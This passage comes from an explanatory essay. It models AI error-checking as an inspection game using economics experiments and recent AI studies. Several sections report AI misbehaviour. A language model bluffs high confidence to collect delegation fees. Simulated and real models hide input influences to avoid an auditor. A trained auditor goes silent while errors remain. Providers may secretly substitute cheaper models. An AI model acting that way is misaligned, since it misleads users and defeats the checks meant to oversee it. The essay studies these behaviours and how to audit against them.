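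Graetz and colleagues also considered an agency whose budget is too small for the audits it would like to carry out. In the basic model, once audits fall below the rate that deters evasion, everyone willing to evade does so. They attributed this largely to the assumption of only two income levels. Reinganum and Wilde allowed a range of incomes, so that taxpayers choose how much to underreport as well as whether to. In their model, a tight budget lowers the audit rate at every level of reported income and increases underreporting, but compliance doesn't collapse.

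Graded accuracy has the same effect for AI. Suppose users have time to check only 10 percent of answers. If the developer can choose only high or low effort, this is too little checking to deter low effort, and the error rate rises from 2 percent to 10 percent. With the cost curve above, the developer still saves money by preventing errors, because users catch one in ten. It improves accuracy until preventing another error costs 10 cents, at an error rate of about 3.2 percent. Too little checking therefore does much less damage when the developer can adjust accuracy by degrees.

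### Both changes together

If the developer can choose any error rate and users' thresholds range evenly from 0 to 10 percent, the checking rate is 10 × e, and the developer's condition becomes

0.0001 / e² = F × 10 × e.

With a penalty of $1, this gives e³ = 0.00001, so the error rate is about 2.15 percent and users check about 21.5 percent of answers. Only a user whose threshold exactly equals that error rate is indifferent between checking and not checking.

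The next table compares the four versions. Each cell gives the checking rate first and the error rate second, all calculated from the model.

| Change | Two effort levels, identical users | Graded accuracy, identical users | Two effort levels, differing users | Graded accuracy, differing users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22%, 2% | 25%, 2% | 22%, 2.2% | 21.5%, 2.15% |
| Every check costs twice as much | 22%, 4% | 6.25%, 4% | 22%, 4.4% | 13.6%, 2.7% |
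| Penalty doubles, or accuracy costs half as much | 11%, 2% | 12.5%, 2% | 11%, 1.1% | 17.1%, 1.7% |
| A check catches only half of all errors | 44%, 4% | 12.5%, 4% | 44%, 8.9% | 17.1%, 3.4% |

The small differences in the first row have no significance, since the cost curve was not chosen to match the 2-cent effort saving.

In the last column, neither half of the classical result holds, and every input affects both rates. Most of the effects are also milder. Doubling the penalty lowers errors by about a fifth, but it halved them when users differed and the developer had only two effort levels. As users check less, the developer has less incentive to prevent errors, and each further error takes more effort to prevent than the last.

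Unlike in the classical version, the higher penalty benefits users who don't check. If an uncaught error costs each of them $50, their average loss per answer falls from $1.08 to $0.86. Users whose checks cost less than $0.86 still check, and their costs don't change.

The figures depend on the even spread of thresholds and the shape of the cost curve. If most users had thresholds near 2 percent, the results would be closer to those in the second column. If preventing an error always cost about the same, they would be closer to those in the third.

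Less reliable checks lead users to check more when the developer chooses between two effort levels, but less when accuracy is graded. With two effort levels, if checks catch only half of all errors, users have to check twice as many answers to keep the developer indifferent between the levels. With graded accuracy, users check less because errors become more common and it takes less pressure to get the developer to prevent the next one. In the last column, users check 17.1 percent of answers both when the penalty doubles and when checks catch only half of all errors, but errors are twice as common in the second case.

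## Do players in experiments behave as the equilibrium says?

In laboratory inspection games, harsher penalties reduce inspection, but by much less than the equilibrium predicts. They usually reduce violations too, although the equilibrium of Tsebelis's version of the game predicts that they won't.

### Thieves and inspectors in Leipzig

*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) reports the most direct test of Tsebelis's claim, an experiment with 196 students at the University of Leipzig. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) describes the design in full. The students first earned money in a quiz, and then half of them became potential thieves and half became inspectors. In each of 30 rounds, a computer randomly formed groups of two potential thieves and two inspectors. The potential thieves could steal from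 each other, and each inspector could pay to find out what one of the potential thieves had done.

A thief gained 5 points from each theft, and the victim lost 10. An inspector gave up 5 points for each inspection and gained 10 if it uncovered a theft. The penalty for a detected theft was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. Half of the sessions began with the low penalty and half with the high one, so that the effect of players' growing experience could not be mistaken for an effect of the penalty.

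Inspectors are indifferent when half of the potential thieves steal, whatever the penalty. Thieves are indifferent when the inspection rate times the penalty equals 5 points, which means an inspection rate of 83 percent under the low penalty and 20 percent under the high one. The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the 15 round-by-round averages.

| | Predicted | Observed, low penalty first | Observed, high penalty first |
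|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection, low penalty | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspection, high penalty | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |
| Theft, low penalty | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Theft, high penalty | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |

In slides for a 2006 conference, Rauhut estimated that the higher penalty lowered inspection by 15 percentage points, about a quarter of the 63 the equilibrium predicts. The higher penalty also lowered theft by 21 points, although the equilibrium predicts no change.

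The players responded to their incentives, but many still acted against them. At the middle of the observed ranges, a theft gained the thief 1.5 to 2 points on average under the low penalty and lost the thief 4 to 7 under the high one. About two thirds of potential thieves stole when they could expect to gain by it, and a third to a half still stole when they could expect to lose.

The inspectors had less reason to think hard than the potential thieves, because a point was worth only 2 euro cents to an inspector but 10 to a potential thief. An inspector could gain or lose at most 10 cents by inspecting. This may partly explain why inspection responded so weakly, but the experiment didn't test this because it didn't vary the exchange rate.

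Rauhut also compared the players with a learning model called fictitious play, in which each player assumes that opponents will keep behaving as they have on average so far and chooses the best response. By this standard, people learned slowly. AI users would probably learn even more slowly, because an error they miss may not be discovered for months.

### Rewards, fines and bonuses

The equilibrium also predicts that stronger rewards for inspectors will reduce violations without increasing inspection. In a 2015 experiment, Rauhut tested this with 200 participants in a similar game of theft and inspection. Stronger rewards reduced theft, but they also increased inspection. Rauhut calls the effect of a player's incentives on the opponent's behaviour the "strategic incentive effect" and their effect on the player's own behaviour the "own incentive effect". The equilibrium predicts only the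 strategic effect, but his experiments found both.

This result favours Tsebelis's advice to change the police's payoffs over Andreozzi's warning that rewarding the police increases crime. However, Andreozzi's result is about inspectors who move first, so the experiment doesn't refute it. The equivalent for AI would be that easier checks lead to both fewer errors and more checking, whereas the two-effort version of the running example predicts only fewer errors.

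*Encouraging compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) compares fines for people who break a standard with bonuses for people who keep it. In its game, standard theory predicts that fines reduce violations and bonuses increase them. The bonus prediction follows from the rule that violations depend on the inspector's payoffs. An inspector who has to pay a bonus whenever an inspection finds good behaviour has less reason to inspect, so violations must become more common before inspecting is worthwhile again. A fine that goes to the inspector has the opposite effect, as in the tax example from Chiarini and Marzano. In the experiment, fines did reduce violations, but bonuses had a much weaker effect than the theory predicts.

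The success of fines in that game is therefore not evidence against the equilibrium. The evidence that penalties work even when the equilibrium predicts they won't comes mainly from Rauhut's experiment with 196 students, in which inspectors received the same 10 points for detecting a theft under both penalties.

In *An experimental test of the deterrence hypothesis*, Hörisch and Strassmair (2008) let participants steal from another participant's earnings and varied the severity and probability of punishment themselves, so no inspector could relax in response. They compared participants who faced different incentives and found that stronger deterrence led to more stealing, except when it was very strong. Selfish participants responded to deterrence as expected, but others had been holding back out of fairness, and the threat of punishment seems to have weakened that motive. A firm that weighs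 costs against revenue is probably more like the selfish participants.

### Matching pennies with unequal prizes

Experiments with matching pennies test the same logic without thieves or inspectors. In the ordinary version, both players should, in equilibrium, choose each side half the time. If one player's prize for a particular match rises, that player should still choose each side half the time, and only the opponent's frequencies should change.

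In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) ran several versions of this game, each played only once. With equal prizes of 80 cents, players chose the two sides about equally often, as predicted. When the first player's prize for matching on one side rose to $3.20, 96 percent of first players chose that side. When it fell to 44 cents, only 8 percent did. Their opponents came much closer to the equilibrium. They chose that side 16 percent of the time when the prize was large, against a prediction of 12.5 percent, and 80 percent of the time when it was small, against a prediction of 91 percent.

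People who play only once cannot learn from experience that their opponents will anticipate their choices, so the effect may shrink with practice. In *Games with Unique, Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, Jack Ochs (1995) had people play similar games repeatedly. They still favoured the side with the larger prize, but far less strongly than people who played once.

### Quantal response equilibrium

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed an equilibrium for such players in 1995. In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose better options more often than worse ones but do not always choose the best. The usual formula for the probability of choosing option A over option B is

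P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ × (U(A) − U(B)))),

where U is the average payoff of an option, given how the other side behaves, and λ measures how precisely players respond to differences in payoff. When λ is zero, they choose at random. As λ grows, they come closer to always choosing the better option, and the equilibrium approaches the ordinary mixed one. Both players' probabilities must satisfy the formula at once, so each side responds to how the other really behaves, mistakes included.

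In Rauhut's game, raising the penalty from 6 to 25 points must reduce theft if inspectors respond imprecisely to their payoffs. For theft to stay at 50 percent, stealing and not stealing would have to be equally profitable, which requires inspection to fall to 20 percent. But imprecise inspectors inspect that rarely only if inspecting is clearly worse for them, and at 50 percent theft they do equally well either way. In the ordinary equilibrium, theft can stay at 50 percent because an indifferent inspector may inspect at any rate.

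The next table applies the formula to that game. When one option is better by 5 points, players choose it 73 percent of the time at a precision of 0.2 and 99 percent of the time at a precision of 1.

| | Inspection, low penalty | Inspection, high penalty | Theft, low penalty | Theft, high penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary equilibrium | 83% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Precision of 1 | 76% | 22% | 61% | 37% |
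| Precision of 0.2 | 54% | 39% | 59% | 28% |
| Observed ranges | 48–64% | 31–56% | 54–72% | 33–52% |

With the lower precision, the formula's predictions for the inspection rates and for the theft rate under the low penalty fall within the observed ranges, but it predicts less theft under the high penalty than was observed. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, found that quantal response equilibrium explains behaviour in many such games very well once it allows for risk aversion. Allowing for it would not correct the high-penalty prediction here, because risk-averse players would steal even less.

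Rauhut and Junker explain the same data with simulated players whose decisions include random noise. Without noise, the players' average rates matched the ordinary equilibrium. When noise made up about half of each decision, the rates resembled those of the students. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters crime because people are not fully rational, the reverse of the usual view that it works on rational offenders. Their simulations make this plausible, but they chose the amount of noise to fit data they already had, and they note that the results depend on the kind of noise.

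In the running example, the developer may choose more precisely than users do, because it sets its effort for millions of answers and so has more reason to calculate carefully than a user deciding about one. Suppose the developer always chooses the more profitable option, and users have a precision of 5 per dollar, so that they check 92 percent of the time when a check is worth 50 cents more than it costs. The developer is still indifferent only when users check 22 percent of answers. Users check that rarely only if checking is slightly worse for them than not checking, so the error rate is 1.5 percent instead of 2. Doubling the penalty lowers checking to 11 percent and the error rate to about 1.2 percent.

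Checking now rises gradually with the error rate, as it does when users have different checking thresholds, so the penalty again reduces errors. Doubling the checking cost raises errors to 3.5 percent but leaves checking at 22 percent. Users' own costs affect how much they check only if the developer also responds gradually.

### When the inspector is a language model

In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) built an inspection game between two language models at Princeton University. One model, the solver, answers a question, and the other, the auditor, decides whether to challenge the answer. Neither is a customer or a firm. The researchers set both models' rewards and trained them by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earned a high reward more likely.

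In their basic theory, the solver gains a bonus Ω from a persuasive but bad answer. It receives r_A if its answer passes an audit or escapes one, and r_M if an audit finds the answer bad. The auditor earns r_catch for finding a bad answer, pays r_audit for every audit, and loses a further r_fp if the answer turns out to be good. The equilibrium is

share of good answers = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp),

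audit rate = Ω / (r_A − r_M).

The solver's penalty is the gap between r_A and r_M. If a catch adds 1 to the auditor's payoff, an audit subtracts 0.1 and false alarms subtract nothing more, 90 percent of answers are good. With a bonus of 0.2 and a penalty of 2, the auditor audits 10 percent of answers. Doubling the penalty halves the audit rate and leaves the share of good answers at 90 percent. Agarwal and colleagues don't claim this formula is new and trace it to Tsebelis.

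Agarwal and colleagues want to avoid this equilibrium. The best outcome for the people in charge is a solver that gives good answers and an auditor that rarely needs to act. With fixed rewards that outcome doesn't last, because a solver that is rarely audited gains by giving bad answers. Models that learn don't reliably settle at the mixed equilibrium either. Because training changes models only gradually, Agarwal and colleagues propose to keep adjusting the rewards to hold the models near the desired outcome.

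### Training the solver and the auditor

In the experiment, the solver and the auditor both began as copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open model for programming. The solver either wrote a Python program or declined to answer. The auditor read the problem and the program, then either wrote one test meant to expose a bug or declined to challenge the program. Hidden tests established whether the program was correct.

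Training ran for 80 rounds, each with 75 steps for the solver and then 75 for the auditor. Before each round, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had produced good results or that it had rarely tried. It scored a correct, unchallenged program 1, a caught error 0.5, a refusal to answer 0.1 and an uncaught error −1.

Agarwal and colleagues count every incorrect program as a hallucination and report hallucinations as a share of all attempts and refusals. On 200 problems kept out of training, their method's rate fell from 61.9 to 28.6 percent. That is 52 percent lower than the 59.8 percent reached by the best of the three comparison methods, which kept one plausible set of rewards throughout. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems, their method's rate was 56.75 percent, 32 percent lower than the 84 percent of a different comparison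 method, which rewarded only correct outcomes and never subtracted points.

Much of the reduction came from refusing to answer. The trained solver was good at choosing which problems to decline. When the researchers forced it to answer the LiveCodeBench problems it had declined, 99 percent of its programs failed. But when they forced it to answer every problem, 85 percent failed, about the same as for the original model. So on that benchmark, the solver had learned when to decline but hadn't become better at programming. It solved fewer problems overall than the solver trained with rewards only for correct outcomes, and scored lower on the researchers' own table of values.

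A solver can reach an even lower hallucination rate just by declining to answer. In another run, the researchers trained a solver without an auditor and gave it a small reward for declining. It declined 97.5 percent of the problems kept out of training and hallucinated on 1 percent.

It is also uncertain how much the controller's choices contributed. By the end, its estimates for the eight sets of rewards were almost identical, and it had used each set between 8 and 11 times. A controller that switched among the sets at random might have done as well, and none of the three main comparison methods tests this. Each method had only one training run, so chance may account for some of the differences. The auditor's own training mattered less than the solver's. On the researchers' scale of values, the final solver scored 0.21 with the final auditor and 0.18 with an untrained one, while the untrained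 solver scored 0.09 with the final auditor.

The clearest sign of an inspection game comes from the run with one fixed set of rewards. Partway through, the auditor was declining to challenge 99.7 percent of programs. There were still many errors to find, since about 60 percent of the solver's output on problems kept out of training was wrong at the end of that run. This counts against Agarwal and colleagues' explanation, which is that the lack of challenges was the predicted side effect of a more reliable solver leaving the auditor little to find.

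The rewards may be another explanation. The auditor lost 2 points for an invalid test and 1 for a false alarm, gained 1 for a catch, and lost nothing by declining to challenge a bad program. An auditor that often wrote faulty tests could therefore do better by staying silent, even when most programs were wrong. Users in the running example are in the same position when a check costs more than $5. An uncaught error earned the solver 0.1 points, the same as declining to answer, so the solver risked little by answering if the auditor stayed silent.

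## Does it matter who commits first and what the other side can see?

So far, users and the developer have each chosen without knowing the other's choice, which costs users $1.00 per answer on average in the running example. Letting either side make its choice known first can make users better off without harming the developer.

### When users commit to checking

Suppose users commit to checking slightly more than 22 percent of answers, whatever the error rate, and the developer believes them. Low effort now costs the developer more in penalties than it saves, so it chooses high effort every time and errors fall to 1 percent. Users pay 22 cents per answer for checks and lose 39 cents to the errors they don't catch, so their average cost falls from $1.00 to 61 cents. The developer is no worse off, because its penalties minus its savings on effort come to about 0.2 cents per answer with or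 without the commitment.

Maschler's idea of letting the inspector announce a mixed strategy in advance became known as inspector leadership. Von Stengel shows that the inspector commits to the same rate as in the simultaneous equilibrium but gains because the inspectee now always complies. At a checking rate of exactly 22 percent, the developer would still be indifferent, but users could make it prefer to comply by checking slightly more. Maschler let only the inspector make announcements, because an inspectee who has promised to do a duty can't openly threaten to break that promise, so a developer could hardly announce that it will cut corners on one answer in nine.

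Once users' promise to check has led the developer to reduce errors, it is no longer worth keeping, as Tsebelis argued about the police. With errors at 1 percent, users who quietly stopped checking would lower their costs from 61 cents to 50. A developer that expected this would return to low effort, restoring the old equilibrium. Von Stengel imagines deciding when to inspect with a roulette wheel whose odds the inspectee can verify. AI users have no such device, but a developer can count complaints, and users who kept their promise would report about 2,200 errors in every million answers.

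An inspectee can also wait for a limited supply of checks to run out. In von Stengel's extension of Dresher's game, the inspectee complies while any inspections remain, then violates freely. A customer who tests an AI system heavily during a trial month and then visibly stops invites the same behaviour from the developer.

Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, report that various international safeguards systems use inspector leadership, in which the inspector commits to a strategy first. In their model, the inspector announces which measurements will raise an alarm, and the inspectee then decides whether to comply.

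With graded accuracy, users who commit first have to check more and gain less. On the cost curve used earlier, if users check a share y of answers, the developer chooses an error rate of 1 percent divided by the square root of y. Users do best by committing to check about 53 percent of answers, compared with 25 percent in the simultaneous equilibrium. Errors then fall from 2 percent to about 1.4 percent, and users' average cost falls to 85 cents. If the price of a check then fell to 75 cents, users would commit to checking 68 percent of answers, and errors would fall to 1.2 percent. Andreozzi's warning about rewarding the police therefore doesn't apply to this version of the game.

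### When users can see how accurate the AI is

Now suppose the developer moves first and users see its effort before deciding whether to check. If it chooses low effort, everybody checks and it loses 8 cents per answer. If it chooses high effort, nobody checks and it loses nothing, so it chooses high effort. Users' only cost is then the 50 cents per answer from the remaining errors. They do better than under commitment because they no longer pay for checks whose only purpose is to deter low effort. This outcome also doesn't require anyone to keep an unprofitable promise.

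A developer that can choose any error rate will choose 2 percent, the highest rate at which users gain nothing by checking. As long as nobody checks, it saves money by letting errors rise. At 2 percent it spends half a cent per answer on accuracy, but just above that rate every user would check and penalties would add about 2 cents per answer. Checking falls from 25 percent to zero, but users are no better off, since they still receive errors in 2 percent of answers and lose $1.00 per answer. Only the developer gains, saving half a cent per answer in penalties. All 20,000 errors in a million answers now go uncaught, instead of 15,000.

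The next table shows the results for identical users, calculated from the model.

| | Checking rate | Error rate | Users' cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two effort levels** | | | |
| Neither side commits or sees | 22% | 2% | $1.00 |
| Users commit | 22% | 1% | $0.61 |
| Effort is visible | 0% | 1% | $0.50 |
| **Graded accuracy** | | | |
| Neither side commits or sees | 25% | 2% | $1.00 |
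| Users commit | 53% | 1.4% | $0.85 |
| Accuracy is visible | 0% | 2% | $1.00 |

Even with two effort levels, users need to see the effort behind the answers they receive. If they saw only an average error rate, the developer could use low effort on one answer in nine and keep the average at 2 percent.

Making accuracy visible helps more when users have different thresholds for checking. If those thresholds range evenly from 0 to 10 percent and accuracy can vary by degrees, visibility lowers the error rate from 2.15 to 1.7 percent and the checking rate from 21.5 to 17 percent. When users can see accuracy, each improvement leads some of them to stop checking, so the developer incurs fewer penalties and has another reason to improve.

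All of this requires a measurement that users believe and that matches their own tasks, and a published benchmark score may fail on both counts. An average error rate of 1.9 percent could mean 1 percent on nine-tenths of questions and 10 percent on the rest. Someone whose questions all come from the harder tenth should check every answer, even though the published rate is below the 2 percent threshold.

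Users also can't tell whether the system that earned the score is the one answering them. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, point out that a provider could save money by substituting a smaller model or running the advertised one at lower numerical precision. As evidence that providers do this, they cite only anecdotal complaints about declining quality. But such substitution is hard to detect from a model's responses alone, according to a study of many auditing methods cited by Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*.

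### When the AI says how sure it is

An AI system can also give users information about individual answers. Suppose 2 percent of answers are wrong and the system marks a tenth of all answers as uncertain. Suppose also that 15.5 percent of the marked answers are wrong, compared with 0.5 percent of the others. Users who check only the marked answers pay an average of 10 cents per answer for checks and lose 22.5 cents to errors, for a total of 32.5 cents instead of $1.00.

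But the developer has a reason to make the system sound confident about every answer. Users now catch more than three-quarters of all errors, so the developer pays about 1.6 cents per answer in penalties, compared with 0.4 cents when users check 22 percent of answers at random. If the system did sound confident about everything and users still trusted it, they would catch no errors and again lose $1.00 per answer.

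Tax agencies also use what taxpayers report to decide whom to audit. *Income tax compliance in a principal-agent framework* (1985) compares random audits with a rule that triggers an audit whenever reported income is too low. The targeted rule does at least as well. However, a taxpayer can avoid an audit under this rule only by reporting a higher income, which usually means paying more tax, whereas an AI system can express more confidence without giving anything up.

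*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies what limits such exaggeration when a provider cares about its reputation. In the model, a user can pay an AI agent to do a task or do it herself at greater cost. The agent knows whether it is likely to succeed and reports high or low confidence. It may be honest or strategic, and more or less able, but the user doesn't know which. A strategic agent acts only to earn the fee, which it gets whenever she delegates, even if it fails. If she does the task herself, she doesn't learn whether the agent would have succeeded.

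Honest reporting can't be an equilibrium for strategic agents in the two-round version. If the user believed that every agent reported honestly, she would blame bad luck when a confident report was followed by failure. A strategic agent could then claim high confidence on a task it expected to fail, collect the fee and keep its reputation. When she knows that some agents bluff in this way and delegates only after a confident report, which is the main case, an agent whose reputation would survive a failure always bluffs. An agent that would lose her trust after a single failure bluffs only some of the time, provided it cares enough about the next fee.

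The researchers then put a large language model in the agent's position and told it its true chance of success on each task, so it couldn't be mistaken about its ability. The model claimed high confidence on 56 percent of the tasks it would probably fail and 98 percent of those it would probably complete. It bluffed about 72 percent of the time where the theory predicts constant bluffing, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate.

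They also tested the model on real multiple-choice mathematics questions, where it had to judge its own chances. When asked directly, it overstated them by about 10 percentage points, and in the game it overstated them by 19. When it reported at least 90 percent confidence, its accuracy was 87 percent if asked directly but 74 percent in the game, so users who relied on high confidence would have been wrong about twice as often in the game.

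In a separate calculation, Arghal and colleagues estimate that the reporting behaviour they measured in the simpler experiment would eliminate 68 percent of the gains from delegation for a user who took the reports at face value. A user who knew exactly how the agent distorted its reports could recover less than a third of that loss, because the reports no longer contain the information she needs. These figures come from one language model facing a simulated, perfectly rational user, so they don't show how commercial systems treat customers. The user in this game also always learns whether a delegated task succeeded. In practice, people who don't notice an error can't hold it against the provider, so reputation does less to limit exaggeration.

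Checking some answers at random, whatever the system reports, might help. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on a different kind of report, in which a model says how much each part of its input influenced its answer. Their auditor checks a claim by changing that part of the input and seeing whether the answer changes. If the auditor mostly checks the parts that the model calls important, the model can avoid scrutiny by calling nothing important. A simulated agent that maximised its score hid 37 percent of the influences this way. When the auditor reserved a tenth of its budget for checks that didn't depend on the report, about 98 percent of the agent's reports were truthful. Real language models also switched from hiding influences to reporting them when these checks were added, provided the researchers showed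 them the payoff of each option. They responded much less when they had to work out the incentives themselves.

When an AI states its confidence by marking doubtful answers, random checks alone may not be enough to keep the marks honest. Suppose users check every marked answer and 10 percent of the others. The developer is then ten times as likely to pay for an error if the answer is marked, so it gains by marking doubtful answers only if an unmarked error costs it more than ten times as much as a marked one. Even then, it might mark every answer unless doing so drove customers away. The commitment problem also returns, because each random check costs users $1 and saves them only 25 cents, which gives them a reason to skip it.

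### Contracts that combine payment and inspection

A large customer can negotiate what the developer earns or loses after a check, whereas the running example treats those amounts as fixed. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) models a client who pays according to results but can't see which model the AI agent uses or how much computation it spends. The main analysis assumes that verifying the results is free, so the client could check everything.

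Saig and colleagues assume that verification is costly. The customer first receives a cheap but rough indication of quality, then decides whether to pay for a closer inspection. The provider's payment depends on what both reveal. The cost of inspection can cancel the whole benefit of a better model. If that model is worth $2 to the customer and costs the provider $1 to run, and only a $1 inspection can show that the provider used it, the customer gains nothing by insisting on it.

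In theory, a customer who can commit to a random inspection rate can always save money by inspecting less often and promising a larger payment for good results when it does inspect. There is no best contract, because a more extreme one is always slightly better. Similarly, in the running example, larger penalties let users check less often. If users could commit to a checking rate and impose a $1,000 penalty, checking one answer in 4,500 would be enough to deter low effort, as in Becker's combination of high penalties and rare detection.

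Saig and colleagues rule out such contracts with either of two restrictions. Under the first, the customer can't commit to an inspection rate, so it inspects at random only if it is indifferent, as in the ordinary mixed equilibrium. Under the second, an inspection can never raise the payment. A best contract exists in both cases, and random inspection still sometimes costs the customer less than a fixed rule about what to inspect.

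They also calculated contracts from existing test data. In one case, the provider could use any of three OpenAI models to answer general questions. Under the best contract, the customer inspected only answers of up to 250 characters and paid 47 cents for each one that human judges preferred to a reference model's answer. Longer answers earned 3 cents without inspection. This gave the provider a reason to use the most expensive model and left the customer 14 percent better off than under the best contract that didn't adapt to the first signal. The result depends on an assumed value of $2 for each answer that beat the reference, and no provider has had the chance to game the length rule.

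*Auditing Without Commitment* (Khalil, 1997) considers a customer who can design the contract but can't commit to auditing. The contract then has to give the customer a reason to audit as well as give the supplier a reason to comply, and audits are more frequent than they would be with commitment. In the running example with graded accuracy, commitment instead raises checking, from 25 to 53 percent, because users there can't change the penalty and can only get better answers by checking more often.

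### Who could commit for scattered users?

Individual users can't gain much from a promise to check, because one person among millions barely changes the overall checking rate. An employer can do more by making checking a written rule, keeping records of it, and planting known errors to test whether staff follow it. But its promise affects accuracy only if it is a large enough customer for the developer to notice.

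A professional body could require its members to check answers, but requiring them to check every answer would waste the advantage of commitment. If all users followed that rule, they would get high effort at a cost of $1.00 per answer, the same cost as in the simultaneous equilibrium. Checking a random quarter of answers would cost them about 63 cents per answer. If only some users were members, a checking rule could still protect everyone, provided members' checks covered more than 22 percent of all answers and the developer couldn't tell members' questions from other people's. If it could, it would make a high effort only on members' questions.

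An independent auditor could commit to checking at a much lower cost than users can. Guo and colleagues propose an auditor that poses as an ordinary user, sends random queries and then demands cryptographic proof that the provider ran the model it advertised. The number of queries needed doesn't depend on how many answers the provider sells. If the provider cheats on a tenth of requests and the test exposes only 1 percent of the dishonest responses it examines, about 3,000 queries give a 95 percent chance of catching it. If each query cost $1 to audit, as a check does in the running example, the cost spread over a million answers would be 0.3 cents per answer, compared with 22 cents when users commit to checking for themselves. Low effort on a tenth of those answers would save the developer $2,000, so a fine of about $2,100 would deter it.

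This method needs the provider's cooperation, and it fails if the provider can recognise the auditor's queries. It also proves only which model ran, not whether its answers were right. An auditor could check the answers directly and announce the pass mark in advance, as in the model of Avenhaus and Okada. In the running example, the auditor could check 200 answers and fail any developer with more than seven errors. This test would wrongly fail a high-effort developer about once in a thousand tries, and would pass a developer that always used low effort even less often.

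The auditor also needs a reason to keep checking when it finds nothing. If its income depended on the errors it found, it would check less as they became rare, like the police in Tsebelis's game. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, analyse a government that can commit only to the overall features of its tax audits, because the public can't verify the details. They find that the government can do as well as one that can commit fully, by handing the audits to a manager whose pay depends only on those overall features. For AI, users or a regulator could pay an auditor for the number of tests it completes, which outsiders can verify more easily than the choice of each question.

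## What happens when many users rely on the same answer?

So far, each answer has gone to one user, whose check protected nobody else. But many people can rely on the same answer, such as a summary at the top of a search page or a report shared within a company. If one of them finds a mistake and warns the others in time, nobody suffers the loss. So each user has a reason to leave the checking to someone else.

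### When the error rate is fixed

Suppose 10 percent of answers are wrong whatever users do, and n identical users receive each answer. A user who checks pays $1. A user who doesn't check loses $50 if the answer is wrong and none of the other n − 1 users checks it. If each user checks with probability y, the two options cost the same when

k = e × L × (1 − y)^(n−1).

A lone user would check every answer. When several users rely on the same answer, a wrong answer that nobody checks costs each of them $5 on average, so a user is indifferent between checking and skipping when there is a one in five chance that nobody else will check. With two users, each therefore checks 80 percent of the time. Both skip the check 4 percent of the time, so somebody checks 96 percent of answers. With a hundred users, each checks only 1.6 percent of the time, and somebody checks close to 80 percent of answers.

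This is the volunteer's dilemma, which Diekmann (1985) introduced in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. One volunteer can provide a good for everyone, and everyone loses if nobody does. He connects the game with the "diffusion of responsibility" that the psychologists Darley and Latané described in 1968. He also notes that players do badly in the mixed equilibrium. Here, each user loses $1 per answer on average, however large the group, which is no better than checking every answer alone. If a hundred users took turns, each would pay one cent per answer on average. Nobody would gain by breaking this arrangement, but strangers who receive the same answer have no way to set it up.

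Real groups don't follow the formula closely. In *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018), people played the game once, in groups of between 3 and about 100. Volunteering didn't steadily rise or fall as groups grew, and a higher cost reduced it only in the smallest groups. Small departures from the formula matter a great deal in large groups. If each of a hundred users checked 5 percent of the time out of habit, more than 99 percent of answers would be checked by at least one user.

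### When the developer responds

Now let the developer choose between high and low effort again, and suppose it loses F once if at least one user catches an error. Let D be the chance that at least one user checks:

D = 1 − (1 − y)^n.

The developer is indifferent between the two effort levels when D × (e_L − e_H) × F = g, so D must be 22 percent, as it was for a lone user. The number of users doesn't appear in this condition. It affects only each user's own checking rate, which is

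y = 1 − (1 − D)^(1/n).

The chance that none of the other users checks is therefore (1 − D)^((n−1)/n). Putting this into the users' condition gives the error rate:

e = k / (L × (1 − D)^((n−1)/n)).

| Users per answer | Fixed 10% errors: each user checks | Fixed 10% errors: somebody checks | Developer responds: each user checks | Developer responds: somebody checks | Developer responds: error rate |
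|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 22% | 22% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 80% | 96% | 12% | 22% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 16% | 83% | 2.5% | 22% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 80% | 0.25% | 22% | 2.6% |

If users left so much checking to each other that D fell below 22 percent, the developer would switch to low effort, and errors would rise until checking was worthwhile again. Free-riding therefore raises the error rate rather than lowering the chance that somebody checks. In a million answers, uncaught errors rise from about 15,600 when each answer has one user to nearly 20,000 when each answer has a hundred users, and each uncaught error then harms a hundred people instead of one.

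Identical users gain nothing from warning each other. Each still loses $1 per answer on average, because the extra errors cancel the benefit of the warnings. They would do better if everyone knew that only one particular user ever checked. That user would be in the same position as a lone user, so errors would stay at 2 percent. The others would lose 78 cents per answer, and none of them would want to start checking.

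Sharing also changes the effect of penalties. With a hundred users, doubling the penalty F halves D, the chance that an error is caught, to 11 percent and lowers the error rate from 2.57 to 2.25 percent. With one user, it left the error rate unchanged. The penalty affects errors here because users rely on each other's checks, which fits Weissing and Ostrom's argument about links between players. But the share of answers with an uncaught error stays at about 2 percent, because the higher penalty prevents about as many errors as the additional ones users miss.

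If the developer can adjust accuracy by degrees, free-riding affects both the chance that somebody checks and the error rate. On the cost curve used earlier, that chance falls from 25 percent with one user to about 17 percent with a large group, and the error rate rises from 2 to about 2.4 percent.

### What the result depends on

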